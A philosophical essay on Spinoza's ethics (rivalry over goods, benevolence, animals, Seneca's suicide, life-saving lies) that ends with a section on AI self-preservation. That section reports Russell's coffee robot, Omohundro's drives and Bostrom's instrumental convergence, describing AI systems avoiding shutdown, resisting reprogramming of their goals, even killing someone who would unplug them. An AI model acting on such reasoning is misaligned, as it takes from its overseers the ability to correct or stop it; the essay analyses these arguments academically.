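A free person strives to preserve his own being, but so do his neighbours, and they may need the same things. Spinoza describes such a conflict in Part 4, proposition 34. Peter has something that Paul also loves and that only one of them can have. Suppose it is a house. Paul is sad whenever he thinks of Peter living there, so he comes to hate Peter. Peter may well hate Paul in return, and each will then try to harm the other.

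The example is awkward for Spinoza because he has just argued that nothing can harm us through what it has in common with us (proposition 30). Peter and Paul share a love of the house, and this seems to be why they quarrel. In the scholium he replies that the shared love does no harm and even strengthens each man's love, much as a buyer may want a house more after hearing that someone else has made an offer. They quarrel because Peter thinks of the house as his and Paul thinks of it as lost, so Peter feels joy and Paul feels sadness. Spinoza adds that every other cause of hatred also depends on some difference between people.

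This reply is only partly convincing. If Paul had never cared about the house, he wouldn't mind Peter's having it, so the shared love must be part of the cause. People can also be rivals before either has what they both want, like two equally thirsty travellers who reach a well with one cup of water left. Spinoza could say that each pictures himself drinking and the other going without, but any two people differ in that way, however reasonable they are. To show that reason removes such conflicts, he needs a good that two people can have at the same time.

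### From likeness to usefulness

Before he reaches that good, Spinoza argues that things are useful to us to the extent that they are like us. A thing entirely different in nature from us could neither help nor harm us (proposition 29), since only bodies can act on bodies and only ideas on ideas. Very little likeness is needed, since a falling stone can kill a man even if it shares nothing with him but extension.

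Proposition 30 says that the harm never comes from the common feature. If it did, that feature would be diminishing itself, and by Part 3, proposition 4, nothing destroys itself. Spinoza then argues in proposition 31 that whatever agrees with our nature is good for us:

(1) A thing that agrees with our nature cannot be bad for us, so it is either good or indifferent.

(2) If it were indifferent, nothing would follow from its nature that helped to preserve ours.

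(3) As far as the two natures agree, nothing would then follow from its nature that helped to preserve the thing itself.

(4) But everything strives to preserve itself, so the thing must be good for us.

Bennett objected that sharing a nature does not make what is good for one person good for another. The problem is that "our nature" in step (3) could mean either a kind of nature that many people have or the nature of one particular person. When Anna eats her supper, she preserves only her own human nature, and her sister is still hungry. The proof does not show that Anna's striving also helps people who resemble her.

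Two of Spinoza's own statements make the objection harder to answer. In Part 1 (proposition 17, scholium) he says that two men may agree entirely in essence and that one may still cease to exist without the other. So what preserves one need not help the other. In Part 3 he stresses how people differ, saying that one person's joy differs from another's as much as their essences differ (proposition 57). Steinberg notes that Spinoza both appeals to a shared human nature and insists on how much individuals vary. The argument of proposition 31 depends on the shared nature, but striving belongs to individuals.

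Spinoza had given a more practical reason in the scholium to proposition 18. He argues that if two individuals with exactly the same nature join together, they form one twice as powerful as either alone. He concludes that people can wish for nothing better than to agree so fully that their minds and bodies form, as it were, one mind and one body. Two equally strong men can move a heavier cart together than either could alone, but only if they push in the same direction, and being alike does not ensure that they will.

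The inference from one person's good to another's is safer when that good is knowledge. A doctor who learns what strengthens the human heart has learned something about every human heart. Her general knowledge of human nature is potentially useful to anyone who shares that nature, whereas the food she eats is useful only to her.

### Why passions divide people

In propositions 32 to 35, Spinoza tries to show that people want the same things if they live by reason. People who are subject to passions all lack power in some way, but he denies that a shared lack counts as agreement. White and black are not alike just because neither is red, and a man and a stone are not alike just because both are finite (proposition 32, scholium). So the fact that two men cannot control their tempers gives them nothing in common.

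Passions also make people differ, because they depend partly on outside causes, which vary from person to person (proposition 33). The smell of tar might cheer a man who spent happy years at sea and sadden a woman whose brother drowned. Passions can also make the same person change, so that he loves on Tuesday what he hated on Monday.

When people act from reason, by contrast, their actions follow from human nature alone, and what they judge to be good really is good. Spinoza infers that they do only what is good for human nature, and therefore for each human being, so they always agree (proposition 35). The step from what is good for human nature to what is good for each person rests on the corollary to proposition 31, so Bennett's objection applies again. Two perfectly reasonable travellers would agree that water is good for thirsty people, but they would still have only one cup between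 them.

Spinoza concludes from proposition 35 that nothing is more useful to a person than another person who lives by reason (corollary 1). He adds that people are most useful to one another when each most seeks his own advantage (corollary 2). He means a person's true advantage, which no one pursues by being greedy, so his claim differs from the later economists' claim that greedy traders serve the public, though it may sound similar.

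However, the people most useful to us are not always those who live by reason. A farmer with a broken leg has more use for a vain and greedy surgeon than for a philosopher who cannot set a bone. Spinoza partly allows for this when he says that people are usually envious and troublesome, but can hardly bear to live alone and meet their needs much more easily with one another's help (proposition 35, scholium). He later remarks that ignorant people are still human and can give human aid, which is the most valuable kind (proposition 70, scholium). So we have good reason to live with the surgeon. Corollary 1 adds that his skill would be more reliable if he also lived by reason, since he might otherwise leave the farmer for a richer patient.

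### A good that two people can have

The travellers have no reason to quarrel if both can have what they most want. People guided by reason seek understanding, and the highest understanding is knowledge of God, or Nature, so Spinoza concludes that the highest good of people who seek virtue is common to all (proposition 36). If Peter explains to Paul how the locks keep the canal from flooding, Peter knows no less about it afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a good of this kind is not naturally scarce and that people need not compete for it.

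Spinoza imagines someone asking what would happen if the highest good were not common to all. Reasonable people would then be at odds, like Peter and Paul. He answers that it is no accident that they can share it. The human mind has, by its essence, an adequate knowledge of God's essence, and nobody could be human without the power to enjoy that knowledge. This assumes a good deal of Part 2, but most of the argument needs only the weaker claim that one person can learn a proof without anyone else having to forget it.

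The food, time and books that people need in order to understand are still often scarce. In a famine, one loaf will not keep two geometers alive, even if both care only about geometry. Spinoza would point out that people produce far more together than alone, and that no one working alone would have the strength to provide the varied nourishment a body needs (appendix, section 28). Cooperation makes such conflicts less common, but it doesn't rule them out.

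The glory that comes with knowledge is scarce too. Newton and Leibniz could both use the calculus, but they and their followers fought bitterly over who had discovered it first. Spinoza describes such rivalry among people who depend on public applause, who each want it for themselves and try to suppress the fame of others (proposition 58, scholium). He writes that someone who really wants others to share the highest good will not try to have a system named after him (appendix, section 25).

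In Proposition 37, Spinoza draws the conclusion of the whole argument, that whoever seeks virtue wants for other people the good he wants for himself, and wants it more the more he knows of God. In the first proof, he argues that people who live by reason are the most useful to us, so reason will make us want others to live by reason, which means wanting them to understand. The premise about usefulness is essential because the fact that a good can be shared gives us no motive to keep others from it, but also no motive to help them get it.

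The second proof starts from the fact that we love a thing more constantly when we see that others love it (Part 3, proposition 31), so a person who loves understanding will try to get others to love it too. But the same reasoning would apply to a man who admires a demagogue and whose admiration grows with the crowd. Spinoza addresses this difficulty in the first scholium by distinguishing the two cases. People who act from passion and want everyone to love what they love make themselves hateful, especially to those with other tastes. If only one person can have the thing, they are also inconsistent, since they praise it but are afraid of being believed. A geometry teacher doesn't have this worry, because many people can share the same understanding, but Paul, before the house was sold, might have told all his friends how lovely it was while hoping that none of them would make an offer.

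Meanwhile, Peter and Paul still want the same house. Spinoza discusses such cases in the second scholium to proposition 37. Without a state, nothing belongs to anyone by common consent, so Peter has the house only as long as he can hold it. Reason alone will not restrain Paul's hatred, because only a stronger affect can do that. In Spinoza's account, people therefore give up their natural right to avenge themselves, and the state enforces its laws with threats. Paul then leaves Peter alone because he fears the penalty, much as the sick man eats because he fears death. This keeps the peace, but neither man has yet acted from virtue.

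### Whether we help others for their own sake

The first proof of proposition 37 makes helping others sound like a way to benefit oneself. A reasonable person might want his neighbours to be reasonable because he has to live among them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Spinoza in roughly this way. On its reading, he starts from pure self-interest and argues that we have a rational motive to be benevolent because we benefit when other people pursue understanding.

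In the scholium to Part 3, proposition 59, Spinoza divides strength of character into tenacity and nobility, which Elwes translates as "courage" and "highmindedness". Both are desires that arise from reason alone. Tenacity is the desire to preserve one's own being, and nobility is the desire to help other people and unite with them in friendship. Spinoza counts sobriety and presence of mind in danger as kinds of tenacity, because they aim only at the agent's good, and courtesy and mercy as kinds of nobility, because they aim at the good of others.

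On this account, a hermit who ate sensibly and studied all day would be exercising only half of strength of character. In *Spinoza on Human Freedom*, Kisner (2011) argues that Spinoza's rational life is much more sociable than commentators usually suppose. On his reading, a rational person makes friends, treats others kindly and takes part in political life. For the book's cover, he chose a painting of a philosopher with his pupils, in contrast to the familiar image of the thinker alone.

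Steinberg argues that both kinds of desire have the same object, which is understanding or whatever leads to it. They differ only in who is meant to benefit. If people ultimately wanted everything for their own benefit, he says, the main division among rational desires would serve no purpose.

The division is good evidence, though an egoist could also have reason to draw it. A running coach who cares only about his share of the prize money still aims at his runner's health, and we might want to distinguish that aim from his care for his own health. Steinberg has better evidence in proposition 71, where Spinoza says that only free people are truly grateful to one another. Spinoza explains in the scholium that the goodwill of people led by blind desire is generally a bargain or an enticement. He evidently thinks that free people's friendship is different. But his proof begins from the fact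 that free people are the most useful to each other, so this evidence doesn't quite refute the egoist either.

Steinberg thinks passions, too, can make people want another's good. We tend to feel what we imagine others like us feeling, so the sight of a beggar shivering in a doorway makes a passer-by sad. According to Spinoza, this pity often produces benevolence, a desire to help the person pitied, so the passer-by may want to help the beggar rather than cross the street for his own sake. Spinoza does not admire pity, because it is a form of sadness, and he thinks reason could lead the passer-by to give the beggar his coat without feeling pity.

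Steinberg deliberately leaves open how reason produces nobility. He needs to show only that people can want another's good without regarding themselves as the final beneficiary. He can support this with his point about the miser, that a desire need not be for whatever gave rise to it. Our need for reasonable companions might explain why we want others to understand, even though their understanding is all we want.

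A harder case is a woman whose friend has a few weeks to live and would like to learn some geometry. He will be of no further use to her. If she wants him to understand for his own sake, she will teach him. Spinoza's psychology seems to allow a rational person to want this, but his first proof of proposition 37 gives her little reason to, because it depends on other people being useful to her. Spinoza also says that her desire will grow with her knowledge of God, however long her friend has left, but this explains how strong the desire is rather than why she has it.

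Nobility is also a desire for something narrower than ordinary kindness. Spinoza says that we can best show our skill by educating people to live by their own reason (appendix, section 9). He assigns care of the poor to the state, since no private person is rich enough to help everyone (section 17). A free person who lives among the ignorant will even try to avoid their favours, because they will be hurt if he values a gift less than they do. But he must take care not to seem to despise them (proposition 70).

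### Where the argument stops

Spinoza does not extend this concern to animals. In the first scholium to proposition 37, he attributes the law against killing them to superstition and "womanish pity". He accepts that animals feel, and so rejects Descartes's view of them, but he holds that we may still use them as we please because their nature and affects differ from ours. A horse and a man both feel lust, for example, but the horse's lust differs in nature from the man's (Part 3, proposition 57, scholium).

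Spinoza makes human beings part of nature like everything else, yet he lets them treat other animals in this way. *Spinoza über Tiere* (2014) notes that he draws no categorical line between humans and other animals, and argues that his naturalism itself resolves the apparent conflict. There is a good case for this, because Spinoza holds that a thing's right extends as far as its power. Animals therefore have the same kind of right over us as we have over them, and we have more of it only because we are stronger. A wolf does no wrong by eating a shepherd. Outside a state, people have no further natural right against one another either. Paul's reason to befriend Peter is the advantage of living with someone who can reason, and he has no such reason to befriend a wolf.

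Spinoza's argument for helping people doesn't extend to animals, because it requires a companion who can share the good that reason seeks, and an animal such as a horse cannot learn a proof. The argument doesn't rest on suffering, even human suffering, so the fact that animals suffer doesn't bring them under it. In the appendix to Part 4 (section 26), Spinoza says that human beings are the only things we know of in nature whose minds we can rejoice in and join to ourselves in friendship. Our advantage therefore doesn't require us to preserve anything else. A farmer should feed his cow well, for example, but only because he wants its milk, and in general we may keep other things, destroy them or adapt them to our use.

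Spinoza also thinks that too much fellow feeling with animals is dangerous. In his version of the biblical story, Adam understood that nothing in nature could be more useful to him than his wife, whose nature agreed entirely with his. But once he believed that the animals were like him, he began to imitate their affects and lost his freedom (proposition 68, scholium).

Spinoza's argument does not support quite so sharp a line between humans and animals. By the corollary to proposition 31, things are useful to us in proportion to their agreement with us, and a dog agrees with a shepherd in many ways. Together they can move a flock that neither could move alone. This gives the shepherd some reason to value the dog as a partner, if not as a friend in Spinoza's sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing an article by Grey, also questions whether Spinoza's principles commit him to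 his view of animals.

Human beings who cannot reason are a more serious difficulty. Spinoza applies his conclusion to the human species, but his argument applies to beings that can reason. It might even include an artificial agent if one could share in understanding. An infant will probably learn to reason, which gives us a motive to bring it up well. A man with advanced dementia will not reason again, and he can do little for anyone. The argument of propositions 29 to 37 therefore gives us hardly more reason to care for him than for a horse, although Spinoza never says that we may use such a man as we please and would presumably have been appalled by the suggestion.

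## Seneca's death and the life-saving lie: whether reason ever chooses death

The Roman philosopher Seneca killed himself because the emperor Nero ordered him to. Spinoza discusses his death in the scholium to Part 4, proposition 20, along with two other cases of people dying by their own hands. Such deaths seem to refute Spinoza's claim that only external causes can destroy a thing. He replies that no one kills himself by the necessity of his own nature, which would be as impossible as making something out of nothing.

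Hübner and Steinberg (2024) note in *Suicide* that Spinoza rarely discusses the subject. His harshest remark is in the scholium to proposition 18, where he calls people who kill themselves weak-minded and says that external causes have overcome them. MacLean-Evans (2023) points out in *External Conditions, Internal Rationality* that the Latin for "weak-minded" means only that their minds lack power. The phrase therefore describes these people without reproaching them, which fits Spinoza's refusal to blame people for what causes make them do.

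### Three deaths and their causes

In the first case, a man happens to be holding a sword when someone else twists his hand and forces the blade into his heart. The outside cause explains this death completely, since the man's wishes play no part in it. Dağ, in *Suicide of Rationality, Rationality of Suicide*, reasonably calls it a murder, and it poses no problem for Spinoza's theory.

In another case, hidden outside causes disorder a person's imagination and affect his body so much that it takes on a new nature, contrary to the old one. Spinoza may have had in mind someone who kills himself while delirious with fever. He adds that the mind can have no idea of this new nature, and refers to Part 3, proposition 10, where he argues that our mind cannot contain an idea that excludes our body's existence. The mind is the idea of an existing body, and it strives first of all to affirm that the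 body exists.

It is less clear that outside causes explain this death. If the man's nature has really changed, he may already have died in the sense that the Spanish poet perhaps did. But then the person who kills himself is someone with a new nature, and Spinoza holds that this person cannot destroy himself either. The hidden causes would have produced him but not brought about his death. Spinoza's explanation works better if those causes are still acting on the original man, as a passion does, and his own striving is too weak to resist them. But then we have to take the change of nature less literally than Spinoza states it.

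Seneca's case is the hardest. In AD 65 Nero discovered a plot against him, and one of the plotters accused Seneca of taking part. The historian Tacitus, whose account MacLean-Evans summarises, was unsure whether the accusation was true or the plotter made it only to please Nero. Soldiers dragged another plotter to the slaves' execution ground and butchered him. Seneca had time to talk to his wife and friends before he opened his veins. Spinoza says that Seneca opened them to avoid a greater evil by accepting a lesser one.

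Nobody physically forced Seneca to do it, and nothing suggests that he had lost his mind. Nero's order led to this death only because Seneca considered his situation and made a decision. Someone else might have tried to escape. Seneca seems to have died by using his judgement, which Spinoza normally counts as part of a person's power to preserve himself.

Bennett denied that Nero forced Seneca to do anything. Suppose you prefer apples to oranges, and I eat our only apple. If you then eat an orange, I have not forced you to. Steven Barbone and Lee Rice replied that the comparison leaves out something important, since you could also eat nothing or buy another apple. Suppose instead that you have to eat a piece of fruit, that we have only an apple, an orange and a banana, and that you like the banana least. If I eat the apple, I have forced you to eat the orange. MacLean-Evans agrees with them,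 and the second case seems closer to Seneca's position.

Bennett also objected that Seneca's own muscles supplied some of the force that killed him, a point that does not depend on the word "forced". If Seneca's nature includes everything that was true of his body at the time, then his nature helped to destroy him. If it includes only his essence, then an inessential feature helped to destroy him, and Spinoza has ruled out much less than he seemed to. The candle example involved the same choice between a claim about a thing's whole condition and one about its essence.

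MacLean-Evans answers that Seneca's nature led him to take the least bad option available, and that Nero determined which option that was. In a safer city, the same tendency would have kept Seneca alive, so Nero's tyranny explains why it led to Seneca's death. This is a good defence of the claim about essences, but it does not save the wider claim, because Seneca's body still helped cause his death.

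### Nadler's case for rational suicide

Even if Nero caused Seneca's death, Seneca may have acted rationally. Nadler argued in 2016 that he did, and that Spinoza's philosophy therefore allows some suicides to be free and rational. Part of his argument is that Spinoza describes Seneca as choosing the lesser of two evils, and says in proposition 65 that we do this under the guidance of reason.

According to Nadler, a rational person strives to preserve his power of thinking and understanding, and the joy that goes with it, rather than merely to go on existing. Nadler cites Spinoza's remark that a thing is not more perfect because it lasts longer. If someone can stay alive only by losing this power, with no hope of regaining it, reason may lead him to end his life.

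Some of Spinoza's other statements seem to exclude this. He argues that all knowledge of evil is inadequate (proposition 64), and that people who were born free and remained so would have no idea of evil (proposition 68). It is hard to see how such people could choose between evils. Nadler replies that nobody is born free, and that a lesser evil is really a good compared with a greater evil (proposition 65, corollary). Seneca could therefore choose it as a good, much as someone who understands the benefit of a painful operation can choose to have it.

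Dağ thinks Seneca was driven by passions such as fear of execution, shame and perhaps anger. If so, he was no more led by reason than the sick man. But Spinoza mentions no fear in Seneca, and in Tacitus's account Seneca is calm enough to console his friends.

Dağ also argues that nobody can know which of two deaths is worse without having experienced both. That standard is too strict, because it would also mean that a patient could not know which of two operations is worse without having had both. A milder version of the point is sound, since Seneca, like the miser, could only imagine the future, so his comparison was probably in part a guess.

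Dağ reports a better objection from the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd. Acting rationally increases a person's power, so a rational suicide would have to both increase and destroy that power. Nadler could answer that in bad circumstances a rational act may only reduce a loss. A man who has a gangrenous leg amputated loses some power, but less than he would lose by keeping the leg. Unlike suicide, though, the amputation leaves him with some power.

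Spinoza's 1665 letter to Willem van Blijenbergh, an amateur theologian, is poor evidence that he thought suicide was ever rational. He writes that if someone saw that he could live better on the gallows than at his own table, he would be foolish not to hang himself, which seems to support Nadler. But he has just said that the question presupposes a contradiction, because he thinks no one could have a nature that hanging would suit.

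### Grey's reply

Grey replied in 2017 that Spinoza's account of the mind rules out rational suicide even if Nadler is right about striving. To choose death rationally, Seneca would have needed an adequate idea of his own death and of how good or bad it would be for him. By Part 3, proposition 10, his mind could not contain an adequate idea of his death, because his death excludes the existence of his body. His choice must therefore have depended on inadequate ideas, so reason did not guide it.

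Nadler answered in an endnote that a free person knows he is mortal. Spinoza assumes in his proof of Part 4, proposition 4, that human beings can die. But MacLean-Evans rightly finds Nadler's answer too quick, because knowing that I will die some day is different from comparing a situation in which I die with one in which I do not.

He suggests instead that Seneca needed to compare only what would happen up to his death, including the process of dying. Seneca could compare a few hours with his friends to torture or a public execution. Both thoughts would be about his body while it still existed, so proposition 10 would allow the comparison. MacLean-Evans adds that nothing after Seneca's death could make his choice more or less rational for him, because he would have no striving left to help or hinder. He accepts that, for the same reason, the fame of the *Ethics* after 1677 has no bearing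 on whether it was rational for Spinoza to write it.

This answers Grey in Seneca's case, but only because Nero had left Seneca no real choice except between two deaths. Suppose a woman with a painful, incurable illness could live for several more years. She cannot decide just by comparing ways of dying, because she also has to compare those years with not existing. Grey can then ask again how she could have an adequate idea of not existing.

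MacLean-Evans considers an illness of this kind and suggests that the outside cause of such a suicide may be a society that has not made it possible to live well with it. This may well explain her despair, and it gives other people a reason to change her circumstances, but it does not show how she could know that death would be better for her.

Seneca's case therefore supports much less than Nadler wants it to. LeBuffe, whom MacLean-Evans quotes, is more cautious and thinks that Seneca acted rightly given the alternative, but that whenever suicide is right, someone's freedom has been "tragically reduced". MacLean-Evans makes a similar point about degrees of freedom, and cites the *Theological-Political Treatise*, where Spinoza says that a subject who obeys a command still acts on his own judgement, whether he obeys from fear, hope or love of his country.

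This seems the best account of Seneca. We can't explain his death without mentioning Nero, so it was not purely an act of virtue in Spinoza's sense. But his own reason may explain how he faced it.

### A lie that would save a life

Seneca was going to die whatever he decided, but in the scholium to proposition 72, Spinoza discusses someone who could save his life by deceit. The proposition states that a free person always acts in good faith, never deceitfully. Spinoza imagines a reader asking whether a man could break faith to escape immediate death, since his own preservation seems to require it. He answers that reason would not advise this.

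Mahon (2013), in *Spinoza, Bad Faith, and Lying*, gives the example of a captured soldier who tells the enemy his own side's battle plans and is set free. His own side will kill him if they find out, so when they ask whether he was captured, he says no.

Mahon was replying to John Bauer, who takes Spinoza to prohibit all lying. If a lie is any statement contrary to what the speaker believes, it need not be meant to deceive. For example, a witness afraid of a murder suspect might say in court that he saw nothing, without caring whether anyone believes him. Mahon concludes that Spinoza probably meant deception, because in the case Spinoza imagines, as in the soldier's, the lie saves a life only if someone believes it. Mahon concedes that the Latin does not settle the matter.

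Spinoza's proof of the proposition runs roughly as follows:

(1) If a free person acted deceitfully, he would do so because reason led him to, since we call him free only insofar as he follows reason.

(2) Deceit would then be a virtue, and everyone would do better to deceive in order to preserve himself.

(3) People would then do better to agree only in words while really being opposed to one another.

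(4) This is absurd, because people are more useful to one another the more their natures agree.

The scholium extends this to the danger of death. If reason advised one man to break faith, it would give everyone the same advice. People would then make agreements, join forces and establish common laws only deceitfully, so they would not really have common laws.

Someone could accept that reason gives everyone the same advice and still deny the conclusion. Perhaps reason advises everyone to keep faith unless they would die as a result. A baker and a miller who followed this advice could still trust each other, since keeping an agreement about flour would rarely endanger either man's life.

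Spinoza has a better answer when people join forces for protection. If ten soldiers promise to hold a bridge together, an exception for danger would make the promise nearly worthless, because danger is when they need it most. So his argument has some force against the captured soldier, who depends on his comrades and has betrayed them. It has less force against a woman who lies to a murderer about where she is hiding, because she and the murderer have no agreement.

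The argument also raises a problem for MacLean-Evans's account of Seneca. He follows Hasana Sharp, another interpreter of Spinoza, in holding that what is rational for a person depends partly on their situation. Suicide could therefore be rational for Seneca but not for his friends. But the man in the scholium is also in an unusual situation, and Spinoza does not let this change what reason advises. Anyone who uses Seneca's circumstances to justify his choice has to explain why similar reasoning would not justify the lie.

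### Honesty against survival

In his review of Nadler's book, Grey credits Garrett with stating the conflict clearly. The free person always acts honestly because he lives by reason. But reason also leads him to seek his own advantage, and a lie would sometimes serve it. The conflict is especially awkward for Spinoza because he calls the striving to preserve oneself the first and only foundation of virtue. If honesty is a virtue, it should depend on that striving, so it is odd that it could require a man to let himself be killed.

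Nadler answers that the conflict arises only if self-preservation means living longer. If a rational person strives to preserve his power of understanding and his life in common with other people, deceit would damage what he is trying to preserve. Nadler's account of suicide relies on the same view of striving.

However, death would do more damage than the lie. The captured soldier may be ashamed of deceiving his comrades and find it harder to trust them afterwards, but he could still learn geometry next year, which he could not do if he were killed. Even if a longer life is not a more perfect one, reason also takes future goods into account, and the soldier has to be alive to enjoy them. Dağ compares Nadler's proposal to demolishing a building's foundations to avoid damaging the upper floors.

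Dağ's own solution relies on section 8 of the appendix to Part 4, where Spinoza says that we may remove, in whatever way seems safest, anything we judge able to prevent us from existing or living rationally. Dağ infers that we may lie if a lie is the safest way to stay alive.

But that section is about what people may do by the right of nature, and Spinoza ends it by allowing everyone to do whatever he *thinks* is to his advantage, which would permit the miser to sit in the cold. In the *Theological-Political Treatise*, Spinoza says that if a robber forces me to promise him my goods, I have a natural right to deceive him. He also holds that a person's right extends as far as his power, so having a right to lie does not mean that reason advises it. The appendix therefore does not answer the question in the scholium.

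Dağ also recalls the story that Spinoza survived a knife attack and kept the torn coat, and asks whether Spinoza would have tricked his attacker if he could. Most of us would have, but the fact that a frightened person would do this doesn't show that reason would have advised it.

Garrett defends a further view, that the free person is an ideal no one fully meets. Spinoza holds that human beings are always subject to passions, and he calls the hypothesis of proposition 68, that people are born free, false. On this reading, proposition 72 describes how someone would act if reason alone led him, but it does not imply that each of us would always do best to act the same way. *Two Ethical Ideals in Spinoza's Ethics* also connects our bondage to the passions with how Spinoza thinks we should live, and distinguishes the ideal of the free person from that of the wise person.

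Spinoza's definition of "good" as what brings us closer to the model of human nature supports this view. A soldier who dies rather than lie will come no closer to that model, but if he lies, he may live long enough to become more rational. The lie could then be good for him even though a free person would not tell it, just as a phrasebook may help a beginner in Italian even though a fluent speaker has no use for one.

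The scholium is still a difficulty, because in it Spinoza asks whether reason would advise a man in danger to lie, and he plainly answers no. A defender of this view can say that reason gives only general advice, since it draws on what people have in common, and that we know about particular dangers mostly through imagination. The soldier's lie would then come from fear rather than reason. It might still do him good, as fear helped the sick man by making him eat.

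This reading fits the texts best. It allows no exceptions to the free person's honesty, and it explains how Spinoza could give a robber's victim the right to lie. It also doesn't require the claim that someone who dies rather than lie keeps more of his power than someone who lies to survive. But it implies that what reason advises may not always be best for a particular person, and Spinoza wrote in proposition 24 as though the two were the same.

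"Self-preservation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for Spinoza's doctrine, because it suggests that a longer life is always better, which he denies. Nadler is right that what matters to Spinoza is a person's power to act and understand. But nobody can exercise this power without being alive (proposition 21), so survival is not a separate, lesser good that a person could give up to keep his power. Neither example shows reason preferring death to a life that someone could have lived. Nero had already decided that Seneca would die, and the perfectly honest person of proposition 72 has never existed.

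## The coffee-fetching robot: self-preservation as a means to other goals

According to Spinoza, nobody strives to preserve his being for the sake of anything else (Part 4, proposition 25). But a robot sent to fetch coffee might preserve itself in order to complete its errand. The example comes from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) cites it in support of staying in existence as an instrumental goal, perhaps the most obvious one.

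### The robot's calculation

Suppose the robot's owner has a 0.9 chance of getting coffee if the robot keeps running. If her brother switches it off, the chance falls to 0.2, since she might still go out for coffee herself. The robot can avoid the brother by taking a longer route, but this lowers the chance by 0.05 because the café may close first. If coffee is worth 1 and no coffee 0, the value of each plan is the chance that she gets coffee.

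If the brother is certain to switch off a robot that takes the short route, that route is worth 0.2 and the long route is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The long route's advantage of 0.65 comes entirely from a better chance of coffee, not from any value the robot places on its own survival.

If the brother has only a probability q of switching the robot off, the short route is worth 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.9 − 0.7q, while the long route is still worth 0.85. The long route is then better only if q is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent. If the long route avoids the brother only half the time, q must be above 1/7. So a robot whose only goal is coffee will ignore a small enough danger to itself. Spinoza's striving has no such threshold, because each thing strives to persist as far as it can.

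The owner could also give the robot a second goal, to let people switch it off, and make stopping them count as a loss of 0.7. The long route would then be worth only 0.15, so the robot would take the short one and let the brother switch it off. It would still have its old reason to survive, but the new goal would outweigh it.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, even if their goals were harmless. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The robot with the second goal is therefore not a counterexample, because Omohundro's claim is about what happens if designers do nothing to prevent self-protection.

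Self-protection comes fairly late in his list. He begins with drives to model one's own workings and to improve oneself. A self-improving system will then try to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will also try to act like the rational agent of economic theory, and to protect both its utility function and its way of measuring success from interference. Drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently come after self-protection.

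Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that a destroyed robot plays no more games, so any action that leads to its destruction has very low value by its own standards. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, although members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

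The nephew's part of the argument is simple. It is harder to show that an AI system will become an agent of this kind. Omohundro argues that it will because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up petrol without getting anywhere better. Other people could also take his money by charging him a small fee for each move. Omohundro infers that a system able to improve itself will remove such inconsistencies and eventually act as though it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

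This argument seems too hasty. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation for his own results, but he is also sceptical of arguments that any well-optimised agent must maximise expected utility. The coffee robot, however, only has to rank 0.85 above 0.2, which doesn't require perfectly consistent preferences.

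The robot's calculation also leaves out anything that doesn't affect its goal. The long route scored 0.05 lower because it made coffee less likely, but an injury to the brother would not have lowered the score at all. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concludes that the chess robot has a reason to kill a roboticist who will keep trying to unplug it, since nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder.

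### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed Omohundro's idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some things would make agents more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

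He applies the argument for self-preservation to any agent whose goal extends some way into the future. He claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions, and the coffee robot's threshold supports no stronger claim.

He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that one feels and might resist by willpower. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. People would stop filing returns if the government abolished the tax, and the robot's reason to keep running likewise depends on having coffee to fetch.

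Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. One might object that enough intelligence would bring moral knowledge, which would change what the agent wants. Bostrom replies that the agent's other desires could be strong enough to override any that its beliefs produced. The agent might also be excellent at finding means to ends but lack a faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

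Spinoza would disagree, because he argues that reason strives only to understand (Part 4, proposition 26). A sand-counter that understood a great deal would, to that extent, want understanding for its own sake. For Bostrom, knowledge is usually a means, and we have no general reason to expect an agent to seek knowledge that does not help with its goal. The dispute is partly about words, because an adequate idea in Spinoza's sense is more than a good prediction. But on Bostrom's view, even an agent that perfectly understood the island's tides and geology might value that understanding only because it helped with the counting.

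### Keeping one's goals unchanged

Suppose the brother prefers tea and offers to reprogram the robot to fetch that instead. The robot would still run for years, but its owner's chance of getting coffee would again fall to 0.2. Given its current goal, the robot should avoid the reprogramming for the same reason it should avoid the off switch.

Bostrom thinks that this interest in keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can move between machines or copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something with its goals continues. (Omohundro adds that an agent with copies will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs.)

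Bostrom's account is far from Spinoza's in the case of the miser. A miser cured of his greed would lose a final goal, but Spinoza would say that he had gained power and come closer to the model of human nature. On Bostrom's account, a miser who was good at finding means to his ends would have a reason to refuse the cure, because he would save less money afterwards.

An agent's reason to preserve its goals can be outweighed. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it has done so, to make a bargain it could not otherwise make. An agent might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro suggests that a system that has become very poor might let an advertiser pay to change its goals. People also change their goals knowingly. Bostrom mentions people who do not much like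 children but decide to have one, expecting to love it when it comes.

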